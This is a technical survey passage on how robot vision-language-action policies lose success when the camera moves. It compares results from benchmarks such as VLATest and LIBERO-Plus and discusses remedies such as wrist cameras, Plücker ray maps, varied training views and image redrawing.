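| Move near | 21.3 of 94 (23%) | 44.0 of 127 (35%) |

OpenVLA lost about the same share of its cases in both tasks, while RT-1-400k did much better in picking. Each gap is only two to two and a half times its standard error, so neither is very certain. Familiarity with the robot may also affect the results. SIMPLER runs its picking and move-near tasks on the Google robot that supplied RT-1's training data, and VLATest probably does the same. RT-1-X, which has the same architecture and more varied training data, kept only 22 percent of its picking cases and 23 percent of its move-near cases. Conclusions about scale would require comparisons with better baselines.

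### Small shifts on newer models

All seven models in VLATest date from 2024 or earlier. Later work mostly uses LIBERO, where models start from much higher success rates. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers much larger camera movements, but a few studies from 2026 include shifts about as small as VLATest's.

The most useful numbers so far come indirectly, from *GS-VLA* (2026), a method that leaves a trained VLA unchanged and redraws each image as if it came from the training camera. This requires an estimate of where the real camera is. If the estimate is off by 3 cm, the redrawn view is off by about the same amount, so the VLA sees something close to a slightly shifted view. Errors of up to roughly 3 cm and 3° lowered the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, averaged over three groups of tasks. At 5 cm and 5°, the success rate on the group with the longest tasks fell by 23.8 points.

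These losses look milder than VLATest's, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. GS-VLA's redrawn images only approximate what a moved camera would capture, and a drop in percentage points is a different measure from retention. The losses were largest on long tasks, which fits VLATest's results, where the models lost the largest share of their cases in the tasks with the most steps.

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test small camera shifts. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces LIBERO-PoseShift, which moves the third-person camera by up to 2 cm and 3°, 5 cm and 5°, or 10 cm and 10° per axis. The middle level is essentially the same as VLATest's range. Each model runs the same 200 episodes with no shift and at every level, including episodes it fails, so selection cannot bias the comparison. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error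 for 200 episodes is about 3.5 percentage points.

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) rotates the camera by 2° to 25° without moving it, and tests changes of position separately. This would show whether rotation or translation reduces performance more, which VLATest cannot show because it changed both in every run. LIBERO-RIG also compares a model's average success with its rate on the unchanged setup, so it does not use retention rates.

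## Ten vision-language-action models compared in LIBERO-Plus

In VLATest, most attempts failed even with the camera in its original position, so moving it could not lower success rates much. Models succeed much more often in the original scenes of LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Six of the ten models compared here complete more than 94 percent of attempts in those scenes.

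For *LIBERO-Plus*, Senyu Fei, Siyin Wang and colleagues changed those scenes in seven ways, one at a time. They moved the third-person camera, started the arm in a different pose, rearranged or added objects, reworded the instruction, and altered the lighting, background textures or image sharpness. They generated 2,000 cases for each kind of change, 500 per task group. The models had all learned LIBERO from a fixed third-person camera, and some also had a wrist camera. Each model attempted the cases even if it could not do the unchanged task, which avoids the selection effect that complicates VLATest. With one attempt per case, chance adds a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

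### How far the camera moved

LIBERO-Plus changed the camera in three ways. The first moved it back along its line of sight, to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance. The second moved it over a sphere centred on the scene, within cones of 15° to 75°. Example images show it swung up to 74° sideways and raised by 15°. The third rotated it in place by 2° to 10°.

Fei and colleagues describe their changes as "modest", which suits the small turns that a knocked tripod could produce, but not the rest. If the camera is 1 m from the centre of the table, a 15° swing moves it 26 cm and a 75° swing moves it 1.2 m. VLATest moved its camera by at most 5 cm along each axis. Doubling the distance halves the size of everything in the image, so a 4 cm block that spanned about 8 pixels in the earlier 224-pixel example would span about 4.

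Large moves also make up most of the test. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, count 992 moves over the sphere, 313 changes of distance and 294 small turns among the 1,599 camera cases in the final benchmark.

Huang and colleagues also scored the three kinds of camera change separately, which the original study did not. They used π0.5, the successor to π0, fine-tuned on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations with the wrist image masked out. It succeeded in 91.1 percent of attempts with the original camera, 45.7 percent after a turn, 13.2 percent after a move over the sphere and 1.1 percent after a change of distance. So a turn of 2° to 10° halved the success rate of a strong model that had no wrist view. This result agrees with VLATest and is better evidence for fragility under modest shifts than the overall camera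 score.

Surprisingly, π0.5 failed almost every time when the camera was moved straight back. This move doesn't change directions in the image, so a policy that steered by the gap between gripper and object should still move the right way, though in steps of the wrong size. π0.5 was probably relying on absolute positions and sizes in the image, although the loss of detail at twice the distance may also have contributed.

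Two design choices limit what LIBERO-Plus can show about small camera shifts. Fei and colleagues removed cases that all or most of their trial models solved, which presumably included the mildest camera shifts. They then sorted the remaining cases into five difficulty levels by how many of four models solved each one. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean a larger shift, and the levels cannot be used to plot success against shift size in centimetres or degrees.

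### What the ten models lost

The next table uses the 2,000 unfiltered cases per change. OpenVLA-OFT has separate weights for each of the four task groups, while OpenVLA-OFT_m has one set trained on all four. OpenVLA-OFT_w does not use the wrist image. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning, and π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens. NORA, UniVLA and WorldVLA come from other research groups, and WorldVLA also learns to predict the next camera image.

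| Model | Wrist image | Original scenes | Camera moved | Drop | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-fast | yes | 85.5% | 66.4% | 19.1 | 24.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | yes | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.4 | 37.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | yes | 97.5% | 58.3% | 39.2 | 36.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | yes | 97.6% | 57.9% | 39.7 | 30.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | no | 95.3% | 16.8% | 78.5 | 43.7% |
| π0 | yes | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.4 | 6.6% |
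| UniVLA | no | 95.2% | 4.3% | 90.9 | 50.3% |
| NORA | no | 87.9% | 4.0% | 83.9 | 41.1% |
| OpenVLA | no | 76.5% | 1.1% | 75.4 | 4.1% |
| WorldVLA | no | 79.1% | 0.3% | 78.8 | 30.2% |

High scores in the original scenes did not predict robustness to camera shifts. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT score within two points of each other in the original scenes but 55 points apart under camera shifts. OpenVLA's score drops less than π0's, but only because it was lower to begin with.

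Averaged over the ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by 62 points and changing the arm's starting pose lowered them by 60. The two drops are no longer close when the models are split by whether they receive a wrist image.

| Change | Mean drop, all ten | Five with a wrist image | Five without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 62 | 43 | 82 |
| Starting pose | 60 | 67 | 53 |
| Image noise | 40 | 18 | 62 |
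| Object layout | 30 | 21 | 39 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11 | 48 |
| Instruction | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Background | 23 | 12 | 34 |

Camera changes were the most damaging of the seven changes for every model without a wrist image, while changes to the starting pose were the most damaging for every model with one. A likely reason is that a new starting pose also shifts the wrist camera's viewpoint. Consistent with this, the third-person-only version of OpenVLA-OFT coped slightly better with new starting poses than the standard version (43.7 against 37.2 percent). Other causes, such as unfamiliar joint readings, are possible, and Fei and colleagues did not separate them.

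The averages need some caution because four of the ten models are OpenVLA-OFT or close variants of it. As in the 2023 experiments, the order also depends on how strong each change was.

The ranking of individual models can also change from one task group to another. On the final benchmark, which leaves out the easier cases, OpenVLA-OFT passed 88.3 percent of the camera cases in the Spatial group and 38.9 percent in the Object group, while OpenVLA-OFT_m passed 55.3 percent and 70.2 percent. The two models have the same architecture, and both score about 97 percent in the original scenes. A model's robustness on a given group of tasks apparently depends a good deal on details of its fine-tuning that don't show up in ordinary test scores.

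LIBERO may exaggerate the problem. Its tests resemble its demonstrations so closely that a model can score well by memorising which movement goes with which picture. Fei and colleagues found signs of this. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, models usually still went for the original object, and moving the target objects hurt performance much more than adding distractors. Training never required a policy that memorised a layout this way to locate objects, and moving the camera changes the pictures it matches to movements.

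### The value of a wrist camera

The most direct evidence on wrist cameras comes from comparing OpenVLA-OFT with its third-person-only version. With the camera in its original position, leaving out the wrist image lowered the success rate by less than 2 percentage points. With the camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 percent of cases and the third-person-only version in 16.8 percent.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Fei and colleagues trained the third-person-only model themselves, on all four task groups, for 150,000 steps. OpenVLA-OFT_m, which also learned all four groups together, is a closer match and scored 57.9 percent. In both comparisons the wrist image adds more than 40 points, far more than a difference in training schedule is likely to explain. Moving the third-person camera does not affect the wrist view, which shows the object at close range just when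 the gripper has to be accurate.

A wrist image does not guarantee robustness, though. π0 receives one and still fell to 15.8 percent, slightly below the version of OpenVLA-OFT that has none. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a fixed camera does not train a network to favor the wrist image, because the third-person image is just as reliable throughout training. π0-fast takes the same images and scored 66.4 percent, so the inputs alone cannot explain π0's failure.

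### Can a moved camera be worse than a black image?

Several models lost only about 10 points under changed lighting, and Fei and colleagues suspected that these models were relying on the wrist view. To test this, they blacked out the third-person image and left the wrist image alone. Three models still had success rates of 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent. With both images black, success fell to nearly zero.

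The accompanying discussion does not name the models behind these three scores. It describes them as models that have a wrist camera and lost little performance under new lighting, which fits all five wrist-camera models in the table. The two nearly equal scores may belong to OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, which are within 3 points of each other under all seven changes, but this is a guess. If it is right, both models did better with a moved camera (59.7 and 58.3 percent) than with a black image, so the shifted view still helped them.

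The model that scored 67.3 percent with a black image did at least as well as it did with a shifted one, since no model in the study scored above 66.4 percent with the camera moved. If it was π0-fast, the difference is under a point and negligible. For any of the other four candidates, the difference would be at least 7 points, and for π0 more than 50. A shifted view may therefore do more harm than a black one, but the published scores do not establish how often that happens.

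A black image is also a poor substitute for no image, because the network still processes it and has never seen one in training. VLA-Zoo's *π0.5 wrist-only* (2026), a single developer's project report, describes fine-tuning π0.5 twice on the Spatial tasks to work from the wrist camera alone. The policy trained with black frames in place of the third-person images succeeded in 137 of 500 attempts (27.4 percent). The policy trained and tested with the third-person image excluded from the network's computation succeeded in 471 of 500 (94.2 percent). A version that used both cameras reached 96.6 percent.

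The two runs differ in more than the black frames. The first blanked the images only during training, so its policy probably received ordinary third-person images at test time, which it had never learned to handle. The experiment is therefore a weak test of black frames, but it is a good illustration of how much an unfamiliar image can disrupt a policy that has a usable wrist view. It covers one task group and one training run.

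A policy that never receives the third-person image would score the same wherever that camera stood, so the 94.2 percent is also a reference point for models tested with the camera moved. On the Spatial tasks with the camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 88.3 percent, π0-fast 87.2 percent and π0 17.8 percent. The comparison is rough because the base models differ and the camera cases exclude the easiest ones. Still, it suggests that the external camera was at best little help to these models once it had moved. Ignoring the external camera would presumably lower scores more on tasks where the target starts outside the wrist view.

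### A moved camera combined with another change

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, making 2,000 attempts per pair. It succeeded in 57.3 percent of attempts with the camera moved over the sphere, 85.8 percent with a new background, and 37.7 percent with both. If each change had removed the same share of successes as it did alone, the success rate with both would have been about 51 percent. Combining the moved camera with new lighting gave a success rate of 39.7 percent, with image noise 36.7 percent, and with a new starting pose 19.1 percent.

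Factor World found that most pairs of changes lowered performance little more than the harder change did alone. The training data may explain the disagreement, since the Factor World policies learned from scenes in which every factor varied, while OpenVLA-OFT learned from scenes in which none did. The camera shifts in LIBERO-Plus were also far larger.

LIBERO-Plus also includes a small real-robot test with a cookie-picking task. Success fell from 66.7 percent in the original setup to an average of 26.7 percent with the camera moved, and it reached zero at the strongest of three levels. New backgrounds caused the same average drop, although they had been the mildest change in simulation. Every single-level score is a multiple of 20 percent, which suggests about five attempts each, too few to support any ranking. The failures showed that the third-person view mainly determined how accurately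 the robot placed the object, while the wrist view mainly guided the grasp.

### Training on views 5° from the test views

Fei and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness with new training data. They replayed the recorded actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, a little over 20,000 of 22,400. They had moved the camera in 4,000 of the 22,400 runs. The actions stay correct for every new view because they are defined in the robot's base frame.

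After fine-tuning on this collection, OpenVLA-OFT had a camera score of 92.8 percent on the final benchmark, compared with 55.6 percent for OpenVLA-OFT_m and 65.1 percent for π0-fast, the best of the other models. The overall score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent.

The supplement gives the difference between training and test cameras as 5° on the sphere, or about 9 cm at 1 m, although the project page states that the training conditions "differ substantially" from the test scenarios. A 5° change is a real shift for a policy trained on one view, but a small one for a policy trained on views spread around the table. The 92.8 percent therefore mostly measures how well the model interpolates between its training views, and it is stronger evidence for dense coverage as a remedy than for generalisation to an arbitrary camera position.

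The new data did not vary the starting pose, and the fine-tuned model's score on changes to that pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. The model became robust to the changes in its training data but stayed weak where the data had no variety. The data also replayed the original movements, so the fine-tuning added new images of familiar motions. More generally, Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *LIBERO-X* that existing benchmarks often give limited or misleading assessments of VLAs because their protocols capture complex shifts poorly.

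Some gains from fine-tuning probably extend to camera positions from another benchmark. *LIBERO-RIG* includes a model labelled OFT-Plus, apparently the fine-tuned one, judging by its name. At that benchmark's fourth severity level, the model's success on the Spatial tasks fell from 96.6 percent to 91.0 percent with the camera turned and to 87.4 percent with it displaced.

Huang and colleagues show that camera shifts are harder to handle without a wrist image. They fine-tuned π0.5 on the public LIBERO-Plus camera data with the wrist view masked. Its score under camera shifts rose from 16.8 to 74.7 percent, but its score with the original camera fell from 91.1 to 78.7 percent. Training instead on 338,575 matched pairs of images, each showing the same moment from the original camera and from a moved one, gave 79.8 percent. Adding a penalty whenever the network's outputs for the two images in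 a pair disagreed gave the best result, 87.2 percent. These training views also came from the same range as the test views.

The team withheld parts of the training range to test camera positions that the training pairs did not cover. The penalty improved success for larger sideways swings, distances and turns than the pairs contained. It reduced success when the camera was 15° higher and the pairs had covered only 8°.

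A real-robot experiment separates familiar from new camera positions more clearly than any of the simulations. Three synchronised cameras filmed every demonstration, and the policy worked from one camera at a time, without a wrist view. When trained on all three views without the penalty, the policy succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from the training positions and 48 of 90 from three new ones. From the highest and most nearly overhead new position, it succeeded in only 11 of 30. With the penalty, it succeeded in 79 of 90 attempts from the training positions and 67 of 90 from the new ones. Success still depended on camera position after training on three views, even though the policy did well from each of the three.

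### Scores on the benchmark in 2026

By late 2026, newer models had largely overcome changes in starting pose, but changes in camera viewpoint remained difficult. The table compares two of these models with π0.5 and the fine-tuned model from 2025. *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OVOA-VLA, which learns to predict movements in every camera's coordinates as well as the robot's. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do.

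| Model | Camera moved | New starting pose | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on varied scenes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 79.5% |
| π0.5, as Liu and colleagues report it | 66.2% | 67.2% | not given here |
| OVOA-VLA | 75.4% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 87.8% |

OVOA-VLA and ΔWAM have almost the same overall score on LIBERO-Plus, but their camera scores differ by 14.5 points, so the overall score is a poor guide to how well a model performs when the camera moves. ΔWAM's 98.2 percent in the original scenes is among the highest reported, but its camera score is lower than π0-fast's from 2025 and 14.9 points below that of the best model in its own comparison.

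Neither newer model has matched the 92.8 percent that came from training on nearby views. OVOA-VLA was trained only on standard LIBERO demonstrations, so none of the moved camera positions were in its training data. Its score is lower, but it is a better measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar positions.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because the testing procedures differ. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested its models on a 15 percent sample of the benchmark, 1,506 cases with one attempt each, and compared the results with published scores from the full set. A sample of that size contains roughly 240 camera cases, so the camera score has a standard error of about 3 points.

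Paired results within the sample are more reliable because both versions of a model face the same cases. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* compares a new training method, JAM, with a baseline. When both started from the pretrained model Ovis-U1, JAM solved 71 camera cases that the baseline failed and failed only 9 that the baseline solved. When both started from the video generator Wan, the counts were 31 and 28. JAM therefore made the Ovis-U1 model much more robust to camera changes but had little effect on the Wan model's robustness.

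## Policies that infer the camera's position from the background

OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.8 percent on the moved-camera cases of LIBERO-Plus after training on many views. Training on many views also makes the task harder, because the right movement depends on where the camera stood, and the network has to infer that from the picture. This problem doesn't arise with a single fixed camera, where the same picture always calls for the same movement.

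Jiang and colleagues suspected that policies infer the camera's position from the surroundings. In most laboratories and simulators, the robot stands at the same spot on the same table, over the same floor. The table edges and the floor therefore never move relative to the robot's base, and a network that locates them in the image can work out where the camera is. This inference fails when somebody moves the robot along the table.

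The arm alone can be a misleading guide to the camera's position. If the arm turns 40° around its base and the camera is rotated 40° around the same axis, everything above the first joint looks the same, but a movement that looks the same in the image now points 40° away in the robot base frame. Only the base, the table and the floor look different. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAIR* that a gripper's appearance depends largely on its pose relative to the camera, so different robot states can produce similar images. To tell these states apart, a policy needs other cues, such as a view of the base or the robot's own joint or gripper readings.

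Joint readings would resolve the ambiguity in the 40° example because they include the arm's angle. According to Nakura and colleagues, who reused some of the tasks, Jiang and colleagues' policies did not receive joint readings. These policies therefore probably depended on the background more than a typical policy does.

### Moving the table as well as the camera

Jiang and colleagues built six simulated tasks: Lift, Pick Place Can and Assembly Square in the simulator robosuite, and Push, Lift Upright and Roll Ball in ManiSkill. Each task has two versions. In the fixed version, the robot stays in the same place relative to the table and floor. In the randomised version, the robot's position and orientation on the table vary, as do the table's on the floor, so neither the table nor the floor shows where the robot's base is.

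The cameras stood anywhere within a 180° arc around the scene, looking down at 30° to 60°. Three cameras filmed each demonstration (four for Pick Place Can and Assembly Square). The next demonstration replaced one or two of these camera poses and kept the rest, so the training data included several scenes from each pose. There was no wrist camera.

The study tested ACT, Diffusion Policy, and SmolVLA, a small pretrained VLA. It trained ACT and Diffusion Policy three times each and tested each of the last ten checkpoints from every run 50 times, for 1,500 attempts per setting. SmolVLA had one training run and 500 attempts. The attempts reuse the same 50 combinations of starting layout and camera pose, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,500 independent attempts would.

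### The camera's position in six numbers per pixel

The team compared ordinary policies with versions that also received the camera's geometry. For every pixel, they calculated the line that runs from the camera through that pixel into the room. Six numbers, the line's Plücker coordinates, describe it:

r = (d, m), with m = p × d

Here d is a unit vector along the line, p is any point on the line, such as the camera centre, and × is the cross product. The vector m, called the moment, is the same for every choice of p, because moving p along the line adds a multiple of d, and d × d = 0. The length of m is the distance from the line to the origin.

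As an example, take the robot's base as the origin, with x pointing forward, y to the robot's left and z up, all in metres. A camera at (1.3, 0, 0.6) faces the robot, and the line through its central pixel meets the table at (0.5, 0, 0). For that pixel,

d = (−0.8, 0, −0.6)
m = (1.3, 0, 0.6) × (−0.8, 0, −0.6) = (0, 0.3, 0)

The table point gives the same moment m, since (0.5, 0, 0) × d is also (0, 0.3, 0). If the camera slides 5 cm to the robot's left without turning, d stays the same and m becomes (−0.03, 0.30, 0.04). If the camera stays in place and turns 5° about a vertical axis, d becomes (−0.80, −0.07, −0.60) and m becomes (0.04, 0.30, −0.09).

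The six numbers for one pixel only partly determine the camera's position, because they would stay the same if the camera moved 10 cm closer along this line. The lines through any two pixels determine it fully, because all the lines in an image meet at the camera centre. The map contains no distances to objects, so the network still has to estimate how far along its line an object lies.

The map matters even for relative actions, because their direction in the image depends on where the camera stands. (Expressing actions relative to the camera would avoid this problem.)

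Diffusion Policy, whose image encoder starts untrained, received the map's six numbers as extra channels alongside the three colour channels. ACT and SmolVLA have pretrained encoders designed for ordinary images, so a small separate network processed the map, and the policy joined that network's output to the image features.

### Large gains on one task and small ones on others

The table shows success rates in percent on the randomised tasks, first without the Plücker map and then with it.

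| Task | ACT | Diffusion Policy | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 33.6 → 60.6 | 29.1 → 51.1 | 19.6 → 54.4 |
| Pick Place Can | 26.7 → 30.9 | 23.1 → 39.3 | 56.0 → 70.0 |
| Assembly Square | 10.8 → 18.7 | 2.0 → 2.4 | 22.0 → 26.4 |
| Push | 29.9 → 37.5 | 20.0 → 30.3 | 39.0 → 43.8 |
| Lift Upright | 22.9 → 34.6 | 9.5 → 20.7 | 23.6 → 33.4 |
| Roll Ball | 28.7 → 29.7 | 19.9 → 23.7 | 27.6 → 30.4 |
| Mean | 25.4 → 35.3 | 17.3 → 27.9 | 31.3 → 43.1 |

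Policies did better with the map in all 18 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect. The size of the gain was much less consistent. Every policy improved most on Lift, but seven of the 18 gains were under 5 points, and the 1-point gain on Roll Ball could easily be chance. Diffusion Policy almost never completed Assembly Square with or without the map, so we can't learn anything about the camera from that pair.

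Even with the map, 13 of the 18 success rates stayed below 40 percent, so not knowing the camera's position was only part of the difficulty. Jiang and colleagues point out that the test range includes some inherently hard or ambiguous viewpoints. Nakura and colleagues later got better average results by supplying the geometry differently.

The main evidence for the background hypothesis comes from running ACT on both versions of each task. Without the map, ACT did worse in the randomised version on all six tasks. This proves little on its own, because added variation makes a scene harder for many reasons. But the map also helped more in the randomised version than in the fixed one. If moving the table had only made the images more confusing, knowing the camera's position should not have made up for it. The simplest explanation is that in the fixed version, ACT was already getting much of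 this information from the table and floor.

This evidence is still indirect. A more direct test would be to train a policy in the fixed version and then move the robot on the table. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test, so their results show that the landmarks help a policy, but not how badly the policy fails when the landmarks are misleading.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RayViT*, trained policies with and without Jiang and colleagues' map on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. They used two static cameras and one on the gripper, kept the setup the same throughout training, and then moved the static cameras. The success rate fell only from 21.8 to 21.4 percent with the map, and from 42.5 to 24.0 percent with images alone. The policy with the map lost less but did worse from both camera positions. It may have relied mostly on the gripper camera, whose view did not change. Wang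 and colleagues suggest that adding the map so late in the network works less well without many training views.

### Actions, crops, encoders and the number of cameras

Jiang and colleagues compared four action types. Relative end-effector movements performed best, and the map raised success with every type. The researchers ruled out the controller as the cause of the differences. Replaying the recorded actions succeeded more than 99 percent of the time in each format, and the relative versions ran on the same underlying controllers as the absolute ones.

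Random cropping improved success on all three robosuite tasks. The training program cropped the image and the map together, so every pixel kept its correct line. Without cropping, each training camera has a nearly unique map. According to Jiang and colleagues, a policy can overfit to these maps and then generalise worse than one that receives only images. Supplying the camera's position therefore helps only if training makes the network use it as geometric information rather than as a way to identify the training camera.

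The form of the input matters too. The team saw no benefit when they gave the policy the camera's extrinsics as a single matrix, converted into one input token. The matrix contains the same information about the camera's pose as the map, but the network would have to learn how that pose affects each pixel. Feeding the map into a pretrained encoder together with the image usually worked less well than processing it separately, perhaps because the encoder had never received such input.

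Pretraining the image encoder made little difference to robustness. ACT did about equally well with an untrained encoder, one trained on ImageNet photos, and R3M, which had also brought little robustness in Factor World. In *RayViT*, a pretrained encoder raised the image-only policy's success from 29.2 to 42.5 percent with the original cameras and from 10.0 to 24.0 percent with moved ones. Moving the cameras still lowered success by 18.5 points, compared with 19.2 without pretraining.

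The team also varied the number of training cameras in a picking task, using the same set of cameras for every demonstration. Policies without the map needed several times as many cameras to reach the same success rate, and the map still gave a small, consistent advantage when there were many cameras. An image-only policy can thus learn to allow for the camera's position, but it needs so many more views that this would be difficult for a laboratory with only a few cameras.

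### A real robot in front of green cloth

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a UR5 industrial arm with three tasks: putting a cup in a bowl, inserting a plate into a dish rack and hanging up a mug. Each task had 200 demonstrations, filmed by three cameras on adjustable mounts. The team moved one camera after every demonstration, giving about 200 camera poses per task, and measured the poses with printed markers.

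The UR5 was too heavy to move, so the team covered the background with green cloth. This removes the landmarks, whereas moving the robot would make them unreliable. The test used seven new poses per camera and two cameras at a time, for 21 attempts per setting. Besides full successes, the team counted half-successes, such as lifting the plate without getting it into the rack.

The map improved ACT and Diffusion Policy on all three tasks, but Diffusion Policy gained less and did much worse than ACT overall. Jiang and colleagues attributed most of its failures to imprecise control rather than ambiguity about the viewpoint, and observed that it often wavered between different ways of completing a task.

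The experiment confirms that camera information is useful on a real robot with few background cues. It does not show whether policies on real robots rely on the background. Testing that would require the same trials without the cloth, which the team does not report.

### Why an unchanged laboratory hides the problem

A policy trained on many camera positions may do well when tested from new ones in the same room, but this isn't enough to conclude that it can handle any viewpoint. Every test picture still contains the table and floor from training, in their usual place relative to the robot, so the policy could be using them to infer the camera's position.

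If a technician remounts the robot turned by 20° on the table, a policy that infers directions from the table edges will make all its movements 20° off, and a 10 cm reach will miss by about 3.5 cm. The policy would fail even if the new angle between camera and robot were well within the range covered in training, because the table edges no longer have the same orientation relative to the robot. The same could happen when another laboratory copies the setup with a different table.

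LIBERO-Plus changed one thing at a time, so the robot stayed in its usual place when the camera moved. Some of the 92.8 percent may therefore depend on background landmarks, and the benchmark has no test that measures how much.

### When the viewpoint gives away the task

Shortcut learning means relying on an incidental cue that happens to match the right answer in training. A policy can use the background as a shortcut to infer the camera's position. It can also use the camera's position as a shortcut to identify the task, if each task in the training data has its own viewpoint.

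Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, demonstrated this with π0 on a real arm. A tissue bag and a snack bag lay on the table in every demonstration. The 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate were all filmed from the left camera, and the 20 with the snack bag were all filmed from the right. The team then tested each task from the other camera. π0 succeeded in 20 percent of attempts, and it often went for the bag it had been trained to pick up from that camera instead of the one in the instruction. Human judges scored each attempt from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (a clear shortcut), and the average score was 0.6.

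Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success in the swapped condition to 75 percent and lowered the shortcut score to 0. In the original data, each camera appeared with only one instruction, so π0 could fit the data without using the instruction. The new demonstrations paired each camera with a second instruction, so the camera alone no longer determined the task. Adding synthetic images of each scene from the other camera helped less, with 55 percent success and a shortcut score of 0.15. These figures are rough because each condition had only about ten attempts, but the differences are large.

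In LIBERO, Xing and colleagues ran a similar test on Diffusion Policy, MiniVLA and π0. They paired one range of viewpoints with one set of bowl positions and another range with another set, then swapped the pairings. When each range was narrow and the two were far apart, success fell to zero. Success recovered for all three models as the ranges widened or moved closer together, and the policies relied less on the shortcut before success recovered. π0 had the same weakness even though it alone started from weights pretrained on large robot datasets.

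They also offer a formula for how strongly viewpoint and task are linked when the two parts of a dataset have no viewpoints or tasks in common:

linkage = 4 / (C + 4)

C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each part, measured as entropy in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each part, C is 0 and the linkage is 1. With four equally common viewpoints in each part, C is 4 and the linkage falls to 0.5. But however large C is, the viewpoint still identifies which part of the dataset a picture came from, as the proof behind the formula shows. The linkage falls only because the measure divides by the total variety. Sharing viewpoints between tasks removes the shortcut more directly, as the third object did.

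Adding viewpoints can even reduce a policy's success. When Xing and colleagues went from two viewpoints to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success in the swapped test dropped to zero. The number of camera positions in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the policy's robustness.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap test in LIBERO with their own VLA. It never completed the requested task from the swapped view, and its shortcut score was 0.73. It usually performed the task paired with that camera in training, so an unfamiliar angle does not explain the failures. Training the policy to predict a representation of the next few frames that stays the same when the viewpoint changes raised success to 58 percent and cut the shortcut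 score to 0.05. On the moved-camera cases of LIBERO-Plus, the new policy scored 68.4 percent, versus 39.3 percent for their original VLA trained on the same additional data.

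## Repairs that leave the action part of the model unchanged

Moving a camera changes the images a policy receives, but not the movements that complete the task. Researchers can therefore correct the images, or the part of the network that first processes them, while freezing the weights that produce the movements, and measure how much of the lost success rate returns. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo et al., 2026) corrects the images before they reach the VLA. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) changes only the image encoder, which turns each image into a list of feature vectors called tokens.

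### Redrawing the image from the old camera position

Novel view synthesis means producing the picture that a camera would take from one position out of pictures taken from others. AnyCamVLA does this while the robot works. The cameras take their pictures, a separate network redraws them as if from the training positions, and the unchanged VLA outputs an action from the redrawn pictures and the instruction:

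action = π(F(I, C_test, C_train), l)

Here, I is the set of new images, C_test and C_train describe the new and old cameras, l is the instruction, π is the VLA, and F is the redrawing network. Heo and colleagues use LVSM for F. LVSM is an existing model with 171 million parameters that produces a new view in one pass, without first fitting a 3D model to the scene.

LVSM needs the extrinsics and intrinsics of every camera, old and new, in one coordinate frame. Heo and colleagues consider this reasonable because a laboratory can calibrate its cameras once during setup. But if a camera is knocked without anyone noticing, nobody will have measured its new pose. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by estimating the new camera's parameters from the images. On the LIBERO-Plus camera cases, using these estimates lowered AnyCamVLA's success rate by 1 to 4 percentage points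 for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, but from 26.0 to 14.1 percent for OpenVLA.

LVSM was trained on videos of real interiors and rendered LIBERO's simulated scenes poorly. Heo and colleagues therefore trained it further on images of 491 simulated scenes, with 64 camera variations each. These scenes kept LIBERO's robot and workspace layout but had different objects and surfaces. This training used no robot actions and left the VLA unchanged.

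Redrawing two images of 256 × 256 pixels took 36.55 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, while the VLA ran about ten times a second. The effect of a delay depends on whether the arm keeps moving. In Lyu and colleagues' tests of their repair, holding the arm still for 0.25 seconds before each new chunk of actions lowered success by at most 3.7 points. When the arm kept moving and the policy worked from observations 0.25 seconds old, success fell by 15 to 48 points even for policies without any repair.

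### Success rates with redrawn images

Heo and colleagues moved LIBERO's third-person camera by a small, medium or large amount, up to 15 cm and 60°. According to Lyu and colleagues, the 15 cm is a change in the camera's distance from the workspace, and the 60° is how far it swings around the workspace. The largest shifts are therefore comparable to the wide swings in LIBERO-Plus rather than to the shift from a knocked tripod.

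The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO task groups. GeoAware-VLA is a policy with an image encoder pretrained to recover 3D geometry.

| Policy | Small shift | Medium | Large | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.2 | 54.9 | 46.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, images redrawn | 95.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 | 69.9 |
| π0.5, images redrawn | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
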